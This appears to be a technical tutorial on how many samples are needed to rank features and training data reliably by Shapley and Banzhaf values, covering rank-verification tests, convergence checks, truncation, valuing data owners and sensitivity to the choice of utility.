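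When all the estimates are equally precise, it is enough to test the leader against the runner-up. This shortcut can fail for Shapley estimates because some features vary much more than others. Goldwasser and colleagues give an example with five variables. Four have nearly equal means and tiny variances. The fifth has a slightly higher true mean and a huge variance, so its estimate can easily rank below third. Testing the leader against the runner-up then gives a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, even though the fifth variable should rank first. At a nominal 5% level, the shortcut names a wrong winner at least 34.4% of the time. The full procedure also compares the leader with the fifth variable, which gives a p-value of 0.42, so it does not declare a winner.

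The test extends to longer lists. To verify an order, the user tests the first feature against all those below it, then the second, and so on, stopping at the first failure. To verify a top-k set, the user tests every listed feature against every omitted one. Both versions keep the total failure probability at δ without further adjustment.

These tests assume independent estimates, but estimates from shared orderings aren't independent. In the four-voter game, voters 2 and 3 are tied, but treating their estimates as independent makes the standard error of the difference 13% too small. A test at the 5% level then wrongly separates them in about 9% of runs.

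*Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure* (Sood, 2025) removes the assumption of independence. The simplest version of its method fits easily with the pilot procedure because it needs only the stored contributions. For each pair of a listed and an omitted feature, the user divides the average difference in their contributions by its standard error, calculated from the differences within orderings. If the smallest ratio is at least 1.96, the top-k set is verified at the 5% level. With 20 features and k = 5, there are 75 pairs to check.

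A user can verify the order of the top five in the same way by testing the top-1 set, the top-2 set and so on up to five, each at the 1% level. If all five sets are right, so is the order. The threshold rises to 2.58, and the running example needs 292 orderings for an 80% chance of verifying the set at one close cutoff. Sood's method also gives a lower limit for the gap at the cutoff, which is more informative than knowing only that the set is verified.

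### Sampling until the ranks pass the test

Goldwasser and Hooker applied the independent version of these tests to Shapley values in the 2025 version of their paper. They checked the tests on neural networks trained on five data sets with 12 to 30 features. For each data set, they explained 30 inputs 50 times each and counted how often a run verified a wrong ranking, treating the most common ranking across the 50 runs as correct.

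With a fixed number of samples, the tests made fewer errors than allowed. The table gives the highest error rate for any single input across all five data sets, whether the estimates came from separate orderings for each feature or from KernelSHAP.

| Allowed failure probability | Highest error rate, order | Highest error rate, top-5 set |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 4% |
| 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 20% | 12% | 12% |

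KernelSHAP's estimates are correlated, so this is some evidence that moderate correlation does little harm. But a run that verifies no ranks counts as correct, and many runs verified few. On German Credit at the 5% level, even the top feature often failed the test, and the median number of verified ranks was one. These explanations used KernelSHAP's default of 2,088 sampled coalitions, so a user who accepts the defaults often gets a list whose order has little support.

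Goldwasser and Hooker therefore proposed two methods that keep sampling until the top k pass. StableSHAP draws separate orderings for each feature, starting with 100. If it can't separate two features, it discards the data for both and draws a new, larger sample, sized by the pilot formula with b = 0. They suggest adding a margin of about 10%. The formula gives only even odds of separating the pair, so a close pair often needs several attempts. SPRT-SHAP uses KernelSHAP and a sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. The test compares how likely the data are if the leader is truly ahead with how likely they are if it isn't, and sampling stops when the ratio is large enough.

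On one input from a census data set, StableSHAP took only 100 samples for marital status, which clearly ranked first, and used most of its samples on features near the cutoff and on one with unusually variable contributions. Spreading the same total number of samples evenly across features gave higher error rates in every setting, often above the allowed level.

StableSHAP's highest error rates equalled the allowed rates of 10% and 20%. SPRT-SHAP's error rates were at most 8%, but it rarely verified the order of the top five.

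Neither method fully solves the problem of repeated checking. StableSHAP's fresh samples make each test valid on its own, but they don't limit the number of tests. If two features are tied and StableSHAP tests them three times at the 10% level, the chance of at least one false separation is 27%.

Wald's guarantee holds only if the user fixes the size of the lead before seeing the data, but SPRT-SHAP uses the observed lead. When two features are far ahead of the rest, its rule at the 10% level stops sampling once they are about 2.35 standard errors apart. If the two are actually tied and the rule is checked every 1,000 samples up to 50,000, they reach that threshold in roughly 15% of runs.

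The experiments couldn't have revealed either weakness, because Goldwasser and Hooker computed the error rates of these two methods only on inputs where the method verified the top k in at least 90% of runs, which excludes tied features. A confidence sequence for the differences would fix both weaknesses.

Goldwasser and Hooker also considered tests that allow for correlation but concluded that such tests need an assumption at least as doubtful as independence. Sood's method needs neither assumption, so it is the better choice for estimates from shared orderings.

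### Normal approximation or finite-sample bound

All these tests treat the average difference as normally distributed and its standard error as known. With several hundred orderings, this approximation works well if no single ordering has a large effect on the average. It fails for a feature that makes a large contribution in very few orderings. If the sample contains none of those orderings, the test treats the feature's place at the bottom of the ranking as settled, with a standard error of zero.

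A finite-sample bound avoids this risk but needs many more orderings. One version of Bernstein's inequality uses the sample variance, so the user needs to know only the range of the difference between two contributions. If a model outputs a probability, that difference can range from −2 to 2. For σ = 0.05, reducing the half-width of a 95% interval for the difference to the 0.01 gap takes about 5,200 orderings with this bound and 96 with the normal approximation. Nearly all of the extra orderings are needed because the sample may have missed large contributions. If the model's form guarantees that every contribution lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the bound requires only about 840 orderings.

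The normal approximation is reasonable for most explanations, provided that the user inspects the stored differences first. If a handful of orderings account for most of the variance, the standard error is unreliable, and the user should draw more orderings or use the bound. The bound is worth the extra orderings it requires when a wrong ranking would have serious consequences and the range is known to be small.

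### What to report

Most published rankings don't include enough information for a reader to judge whether they have settled. In their ten-item checklist, Sarpong and Commey ask for the value function, the baseline, the sampling design and the number of samples. They also ask for random seeds, variance estimates and convergence diagnostics where feasible. The checklist doesn't include which ranks the data support, which is what a reader most needs to know.

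A report on the running example, with 20 features and a single reference input, might contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target and rule | Order of the top five by signed value; 5% failure probability; one test at each cutoff, at the 1% level |
| Orderings | 100 in the pilot, then 292 new ones; seeds listed |
| Evaluations | 7,450 |
| Estimates | Value and 95% interval for each feature, from the new orderings |
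| Verified ranks | 1 to 4 |
| Unresolved pairs | Features 5 and 6: difference 0.004, standard error 0.003 |
| Assumptions | Normal approximation; no ordering supplied more than 3% of any variance |

Readers often assume that the data support every position in a ranked list, so the line on unresolved pairs marks where they don't, as with features 5 and 6. From the difference and its standard error, readers can also tell whether the two features are practically equal or simply need more orderings to separate them.

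Verified ranks apply only to the value function that the user sampled, including its background rows. Hwang and colleagues averaged five runs with different backgrounds to identify the leading feature for each input in the financial-distress data. That feature ranked first in only 70% of the individual runs. The report should therefore state whether each ordering drew a new background row and, if the background was fixed, how the ranking changed when the user repeated the calculation with a different one.

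## Ranking training data

A pilot of 100 orderings takes about 1,900 evaluations for a model with 20 features and about 100,000 for 1,000 training points, where each evaluation is a training run. The values are also smaller. If a classifier's accuracy is 0.1 without training data and 0.9 with all 1,000 points, the average Shapley value is 0.8/1,000, or 0.0008. Doubling the number of points doubles the training runs per ordering and roughly halves the average value.

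### What the standard guarantee costs

Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, calculated how many orderings keep the total error small. They define the total error as the square root of the sum of the squared errors of all n values. It is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

M ≥ (2r²n/ε²) · ln(2n/δ)

where r is the range of the utility. The formula follows from Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound. If every value is within ε/√n of the truth, the squared errors add up to at most ε². A contribution can be positive or negative, so its range is 2r.

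For 1,000 points, a utility between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 2.1 million orderings, or 2.1 billion training runs. Some learning algorithms can add one point at a time to an existing model, so a single pass through an ordering produces all its evaluations. With these algorithms, about 2.1 million passes replace the 2.1 billion training runs.

Even 2.1 billion runs don't guarantee a correct ranking because, as in a large committee, the tolerance is too loose. It allows an error of about 0.003 in every value, four times the average value.

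Jia and colleagues show that giving every point the same score is a good approximation for stable learning algorithms, where leaving out one of s training points changes the loss on any example by at most C/s, for some constant C. No two Shapley values then differ by more than 2C(1 + ln(n − 1))/(n − 1), which is 0.016 for C = 1 and 1,000 points. Equal scores may be acceptable for splitting a payment, but they cannot rank the points. In a sample of 1,000 handwritten digits, Jia and colleagues found that the 367 most valuable images held about half of the total value, compared with the 500 it would have taken if all the images had been equally valuable.

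### How the count grows with the data set

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the contributions, so it ignores that a point usually matters less when it joins a larger training set. Suppose the point in position s of an ordering changes the utility by at most 1/s, up or down. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) note in *Faithful Group Shapley Value* that researchers commonly assume this rate.

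A point is equally likely to arrive in each of the n positions, so its mean squared contribution is at most (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)/n, which is less than 1.65/n. If two points' contributions are roughly uncorrelated, the variance of their difference is at most about 3.3/n. To separate a gap of 1/n with 80% probability in a 5% test, the pilot formula gives

M ≈ 7.85 · (3.3/n) / (1/n)² ≈ 26n

Each ordering takes about n training runs, so 26n orderings take about 26n² runs. For 1,000 points, that is 26,000 orderings and 26 million runs. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 85 million orderings for the same gap.

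A gap of 1/n is about as large as the average value, and most neighbours in a ranking of n points are much closer than that. Recovering the full order is therefore impractical for all but the smallest data sets. But a coarse ranking is often enough. In *Data Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) tested the method on three data sets with mislabelled examples and found the mislabelled points early when they inspected points from the lowest value upwards. Mislabelled points harm the model, so their values can be well below the rest.

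Under this assumption, a small pilot also tends to underestimate the variance, because more than 60% of the bound on the variance comes from orderings in which the point arrives first. In a pilot of 100 orderings of 1,000 points, a given point has a 90% chance of never arriving first.

Sampling by position reduces the number of training runs. It divides the positions into blocks that double in length (1, 2–3, 4–7 and so on). The block that starts at position s contains about s of the n positions, and its contributions are at most 1/s, so every block should get the same number of draws. For 1,000 points there are ten blocks, and about 1,570 draws per point are enough to separate two points whose values differ by 1/n. All the points together need 3.1 million training runs instead of 26 million, and half of the 3.1 million use fewer than 32 training points.

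### Convergence checks that pass too early

Studies of data valuation often draw far fewer orderings than these calculations suggest, partly because the usual convergence checks are easy to pass.

Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*, followed a common practice. They divided the orderings into independent groups and computed the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. Sampling stopped when the statistic fell below 1.05 for every point. With m orderings in each group, the square of the statistic is

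1 + (F − 1)/m

where F is the ratio of two estimates of the variance of one contribution, the first from the group averages and the second from the contributions within groups. Statisticians use this check for simulations in which each draw depends on the previous one, so that groups with different starting points can disagree for a long time. Random orderings are independent, so F is close to 1 from the start. With 100 orderings per group, the statistic exceeds 1.05 only if F is above 11. The check therefore passes almost at once, even for two points with equal values.

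*Data Banzhaf* uses another check, the rank correlation between the estimates before and after a new batch of samples. If all the points have equal values and the user adds 100 orderings to 1,000, the correlation is still about √(1000/1100), or 0.95, because both sets of estimates use the same first 1,000 orderings. Two independent runs of the same size give a fairer comparison, since their expected correlation is zero when the points have equal values.

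### Stopping each ordering early

Ghorbani and Zou's main shortcut, truncated Monte Carlo Shapley, leaves out the last part of each ordering:

1. Train a model on all the data and record its utility v(N).
2. Draw an ordering and add the points one at a time, retraining after each.
3. When the utility comes within a chosen tolerance of v(N), stop training and give every remaining point a contribution of zero.
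4. Repeat with new orderings and average.

If the utility typically comes within the tolerance after 200 of 1,000 points, truncation skips 80% of the training runs. If training time is proportional to the number of points, this cuts total training time by 96%, because the skipped runs are the longest.

Truncation also changes what the averages estimate, which is now the Shapley values without the late contributions. If every point contributes exactly 1/s at position s, the last 800 of 1,000 positions supply about 21% of each value, and truncation lowers all the values equally. The order changes when some points help mainly at the end, such as examples of a rare case that a model can learn only after the common ones. If A has a true value of 0.0010, all from early positions, and B has 0.0012, of which 0.0004 comes from late ones, truncation reduces B to 0.0008 and ranks A first, however many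 orderings the user draws.

The tolerance limits the sum of the contributions left out of each ordering. A helpful point and a harmful one can cancel in that sum, so the error for a single point can be larger than the tolerance.

Tamine and colleagues stopped an ordering after ten steps in which the utility had hardly changed. Their utility was accuracy on 50 test examples, which can change only in multiples of 0.02, so many additions would have left it unchanged. Ten such additions can occur long before a model stops improving. A smooth metric such as log loss changes slightly at almost every step, so the same rule rarely stops an ordering early.

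### Group testing

Jia and colleagues also proposed a method for estimating ordinary Shapley values that uses each training run for every point. It draws a random coalition, with its size chosen by the same rule as in KernelSHAP, and trains one model on it. For any two points i and j, the result counts in favour of i if the coalition contains only i, and in favour of j if it contains only j. Averaging over many coalitions estimates the gap between every pair, and the known total of the values then determines each value.

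The number of training runs sufficient for the guarantee grows as n(ln n)² instead of n² ln n. *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) simplified the method by adding a dummy player who never changes the utility. The dummy's value is zero, so each point's value equals its gap from the dummy, and the method has to estimate only n gaps. For the earlier example (1,000 points, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05), their formula gives about 60 million training runs, compared with 2.1 billion for sampled orderings.

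In practice, Wang and Jia found no clear advantage for group testing over sampled orderings, and they cite several other studies with the same result. Like the unbiased form of KernelSHAP, group testing uses many coalitions that contain both or neither of a given pair of points, and its noise grows with the whole utility. If contributions shrink as 1/s with coalition size s, the variance of a point's estimate after T training runs is about 1.65/T with orderings, and about 19/T with group testing for 1,000 points and a utility near 0.8. Subtracting a typical utility from every result would remove much of the extra variance.

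### Ranking data owners

Many users want to compare the hospitals or companies that supplied data rather than single records. Ghorbani and Zou valued 22 British health centres as sources of records for predicting cancer, with up to 12,838 patients in a training set. With 22 players, an ordering takes 22 training runs instead of thousands, and the gaps between values are far larger.

Treating each owner as one player changes the game, and owners can exploit this by splitting their data across several names. Suppose the utility depends only on the number of points, and is 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 for one to four points. Two owners with two points each would then receive 0.475 each. If the second owner registers its two points under separate names, the first owner's value falls to 0.417 and the two new names together receive 0.533, although the data are the same.

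Lee and colleagues call this a shell company attack. They prove that only one rule satisfies their version of Shapley's conditions and keeps an owner's value the same however the others divide their data. The rule adds up the Shapley values of the owner's individual points. It always gives each owner in the example 0.475.

Summing the values of each owner's points takes much more computation than treating each owner as a single player. Ten owners form only 1,024 coalitions, so the user can compute their values as single players exactly. To estimate the sums, the user samples orderings of all the points and records the total contribution of each owner's points in each ordering. If adding data never lowers the utility, this total lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it directly. About 30,000 orderings then give all ten sums to within 0.01 with 95% probability, whatever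 the number of points, but each ordering takes one training run per point.

Lee and colleagues' algorithm estimates an owner's share without using orderings. It starts with a share proportional to the owner's number of points. Then, for each coalition size, it corrects the share by comparing coalitions where one point belongs to the owner with coalitions where that point belongs to someone else. For a fixed accuracy, the number of runs grows nearly in proportion to n.

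Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, studied what happens when the number of owners, K, becomes large. They treat each owner as one player and assume that the other owners are random draws from one population. They also assume that the utility is a smooth function of the distribution of the pooled data. An owner's Shapley value is then approximately

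(mᵢ/m̄) · cᵢ · (ln K)/K

where mᵢ is the number of points the owner holds and m̄ is the average holding. The factor cᵢ measures how far the owner's data differ from everyone else's in a direction that improves the utility. An owner with typical data has cᵢ near zero.

The approximation's error is of order 1/K, so its relative error shrinks only as 1/ln K. Going from 1,000 owners to a million halves the relative error. The formula can therefore rank owners whose products mᵢcᵢ are clearly different, but not owners whose products are close.

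The analysis also implies that the number of sampled orderings, M, must be much larger than K²/(ln K)² for the relative error of one owner's value to vanish as the number of owners, K, grows. For 1,000 owners, K²/(ln K)² is about 21,000. The requirement assumes that the variance of a contribution stays constant. In simulations with up to 3,500 owners, the variance fell as K grew, and the estimates improved faster than the bound implied. If the variance falls as 1/K, M only has to be much larger than K/(ln K)². The simulations used a simple formula for utility, and the theory doesn't cover models with complex training procedures.

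*Rewarding the Heroes* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) groups clients to speed up their valuation in federated learning, where clients such as hospitals keep their data and send only model updates. In each round, the method sorts N clients into about √N clusters with similar updates and samples orderings of the clusters. Its utility is the drop in validation loss when the server applies a coalition's updates, so an evaluation takes one pass over the validation data and no retraining. On a set of chest X-rays, the valuation took under 15 seconds instead of more than five hours, and across the paper's tests the rank correlation with the reference Shapley values was above 0.93. Within a cluster, however, a formula ranks the clients instead of Shapley values. It divides the cluster's value according to how well each update agrees with the validation data, and clients whose updates point the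 wrong way all tie at zero.

### Values without retraining

Ranking training data by Shapley value requires no sampling for a nearest-neighbour classifier. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) credits Jia and colleagues with an algorithm that computes the values exactly. In the simplest version, the classifier gives a test example the label of the closest training point. The utility is 1 if that label is right and 0 if it is wrong or there are no training points.

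Number the training points from nearest to farthest, and let aᵢ be 1 if point i has the right label and 0 if not. Points i and i + 1 can make different contributions to a coalition only if it contains none of the i − 1 closer points. In the Shapley formula for the gap, this has probability 1/i, so

φᵢ − φᵢ₊₁ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₊₁)/i

The farthest point matters only when it arrives first, so its value is aₙ/n. If four training points, from nearest to farthest, have labels that are right, wrong, right and right, working back from the last point gives values of 3/4, −1/4, 1/4 and 1/4. They add up to 1, the utility of the full set. A user repeats this for each test example and averages the results. Most of the computation is sorting the training points by distance. The ranking is exact, including ties, for a nearest-neighbour classifier, but it may not hold for a neural network.

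*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) instead measures contributions during the training of a single model. Each update's direction is a sum over the examples in the current batch. The method treats each update as a game in which a coalition's value is the drop in validation loss when the update uses only that coalition's examples. An example's score is the sum of its Shapley values over all updates, and the scores add up to the total drop in validation loss.

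For a small update, the drop is approximately a sum of one term per example. Each example's term is then its approximate Shapley value, and a single ordering is enough to find it. Second-order terms add pairwise effects, and averaging over an ordering and its reverse gives the exact Shapley values for those. Cheng and colleagues object to the first-order version because it gives full credit to a client whose update only repeats what others have supplied.

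The values here measure contributions to one particular model. Another run with a different seed has its own values, so a change in the ranking between the two is not sampling error. These values are useful for explaining an existing model, but they don't show a buyer which data would help a new one. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) adds the practical limit that the user needs the validation data before training starts.

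### Noise from random seeds

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples, so the same coalition can have a different utility each time. *Data Banzhaf* measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Over five runs that differed only in their training seeds, the average rank correlation between runs was 0.038 for the Shapley values. It was 0.001 for the leave-one-out score, which is the change in utility when one point is missing from the full set. For any k up to 50, fewer than 10% of the images in the top k% stayed there in all five runs, and the same was true of the bottom k%.

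If a user defines the utility as the average over seeds, drawing a new seed for every training run keeps the estimates unbiased, though it adds variance. Extra runs are better used on new orderings than on repeating the same coalitions, because new orderings reduce the error from sampling orderings as well as the variance from seeds.

If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01, each contribution gains a variance of 2 × 0.01² = 0.0002. This is small compared with the variance of 0.00165 from the ordering for 1,000 points, but large compared with the 0.0000165 for 100,000 points. Because the seed noise stays the same while the gaps between values shrink, the number of orderings eventually grows as n² and the number of training runs as n³. The noise also removes much of the benefit of sampling by position, since it affects late positions as much as early ones.

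If the user instead trained one model for every coalition and computed exact Shapley values, seed noise would have little effect. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 would give the gap between two values a standard error of about 0.02/n, which is 2% of a gap of 1/n. The poor agreement in the CIFAR-10 test is therefore probably due to limited sampling.

### The Banzhaf value and its safety margin

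The Shapley value belongs to a family called semivalues, which average marginal contributions using weights that depend only on the size of the coalition. The family also includes the Banzhaf value and the leave-one-out score. *Data Banzhaf* compares their resistance to noise using two definitions:

- Points i and j are τ-distinguishable if, for every coalition size, adding i instead of j raises the utility by at least τ on average.
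- The safety margin is the size of the smallest change to the utilities that can reverse the order of some τ-distinguishable pair. The size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all 2ⁿ coalitions.

Up to a constant factor shared by all three, the margin is τ for leave-one-out, about τ(n − 1)/√2 for the Shapley value and τ · 2^(n/2 − 1) for the Banzhaf value. For 20 points, the Banzhaf margin is 39 times the Shapley margin.

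The difference between two points' values is a weighted sum of coalition utilities, so a change of a given size to the utilities does the most damage to the ranking when it is concentrated on the coalitions with the largest weights. The Shapley value gives a large weight to each coalition with only one point or with all but one, because there are so few of them. The Banzhaf value weights all coalitions equally, which gives it the largest margin of any semivalue against such changes.

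The theorem doesn't cover pairs that fail the first definition, such as near-ties or points that are better in small coalitions and worse in large ones. It also concerns the worst possible change, which *Data Banzhaf* lists as a limitation, whereas independent seed noise mostly averages out, even for the Shapley value. The theorem assumes exact values, so it doesn't establish how many samples are enough. Even without noise, the Banzhaf ranking can differ from the Shapley ranking because it mainly reflects contributions to coalitions of about half the data.

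The Banzhaf value's biggest practical advantage may be its estimator, which samples coalitions that include each point with probability 1/2. A point's estimate is the average utility of the sampled coalitions that contain it minus the average utility of those that don't, so every training run is used in every point's estimate. *Data Banzhaf* proves that no other semivalue allows an estimator of this form.

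If a data point's contribution to a coalition of size s shrinks as 1/s, its contribution to a coalition of half the data is at most about 2/n, and the variance of the utility over such coalitions is at most about 1/n. Telling apart two points whose Banzhaf values differ by 1/n then takes about 63n training runs, plus extra runs to account for variation between seeds. The table uses the same test as before, with a seed standard deviation of 0.01.

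| Training points | Orderings, no seed noise | Orderings, with seed noise | Shapley training runs, with seed noise | Banzhaf training runs, with seed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26,000 | 29,000 | 29 million | 69,000 |
| 10,000 | 260,000 | 570,000 | 5.7 billion | 1.3 million |
| 100,000 | 2.6 million | 34 million | 3.4 trillion | 69 million |

In the CIFAR-10 test, the average rank correlation between seeds was 0.856 for Banzhaf values and 0.038 for Shapley values. Part of this difference may come from the estimator rather than the safety margin.

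A steadier ranking is not always more useful. *Data Banzhaf* also tested how well each score identified mislabelled points in 13 data sets when the utility was noisy. The Banzhaf value did better than the Shapley value on eight, the same on one and worse on four. On the Wind data set, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.36 for the Banzhaf value and 0.57 for the Shapley value. According to *Accelerated Shapley Value Approximation for Data Evaluation* (2023), the Banzhaf value is meant to give better rankings for selecting data, while fair payment depends on the Shapley values themselves.

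### The choice of utility

Even exact values depend on how the user scores a model. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, studied choices that leave the final model unchanged but alter the values of its training points. They used three classification tasks and two regression tasks, and varied one choice at a time:

- the size, up to 10% of the data, below which a coalition counts as having no data;
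- mean squared error or its square root, for regression;
- the relative cost of false positives, for classification.

Across all the tests, the choice of minimum size changed whether a filter that drops the lowest 10% would remove a point for 2% to 5% of the points, which is a fifth to a half of the number the filter drops. On a credit data set, the same choice could raise the median point's payment by about five times the average payment.

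The minimum size matters so much because the Shapley value depends heavily on small coalitions. If contributions are exactly 1/s, the first 100 of 1,000 positions account for 69% of a point's value. Many learning methods have no natural result for a handful of examples, so someone has to choose one. Diehl and Wilson found that one widely used software package ignores coalitions of fewer than five points by default.

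Taking the square root of the error never changes which of two models is better, but it changes the size of the improvements. Suppose point A lowers the squared error from 16 to 9 and point B lowers it from 4 to 0.25. A's improvement is larger (7 against 3.75), but after taking square roots, B's is larger (1.5 against 1). Taking the square root doesn't change the leave-one-out ranking, because that ranking compares only models trained on all but one point.

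The Banzhaf rankings were much steadier than the Shapley rankings when the minimum size changed, because small coalitions have almost no weight in the Banzhaf rankings. The two kinds of ranking were about equally unstable when either of the other two choices changed.

Tamine and colleagues (2025) compared whole rankings. They trained logistic regression models on 100 points from each of eight data sets and used the same orderings for every metric, so that sampling noise would not explain differences between the rankings. The table shows Kendall's rank correlation between the rankings for two pairs of metrics.

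| Data set | Accuracy and F1, Shapley | Accuracy and F1, Banzhaf | Accuracy and log loss, Shapley | Accuracy and log loss, Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.59 | 0.18 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 | −0.53 | 0.14 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 | −0.59 | 0.38 |
| Heart | 0.64 | 0.96 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| CPU | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.55 | −0.53 |
| 2DPlanes | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
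| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.58 | −0.01 |

On the Credit data, the Shapley rankings for accuracy and F1 order only about 27% of pairs the same way. The Banzhaf ranking is steadier than the Shapley ranking between these two metrics on seven of the eight data sets. Between accuracy and log loss it is steadier on only three, and on the CPU data the two Banzhaf rankings are closer to opposite than to identical. The evidence that Banzhaf rankings are more stable therefore depends on which metrics are compared.

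If every model predicted the same number of positives, accuracy and F1 would both rise linearly with the number of correct positives and give identical rankings. The rankings must therefore differ because some coalitions lead to different numbers of positive predictions. Small coalitions are the most likely source of the difference, because their mix of classes varies most, and the Banzhaf value nearly ignores them.

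Because Shapley values are additive, checking how sensitive a ranking is to the metric takes little computation. If the utility is a weighted average of two metrics, each point's value is the same weighted average of its values for the two metrics. Suppose A's values are 0.004 for the first metric and 0.001 for the second, and B's are 0.002 for both. A ranks above B whenever the first metric's weight is more than 1/3. Tamine and colleagues used this idea to create a robustness score, which measures how far the weights can move before a given number of pairs swap order.

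Training takes nearly all the computation, so scoring each trained model with several metrics adds little more. The same training runs then give a ranking for every metric, and the training points near the bottom of every ranking are the safest to remove.
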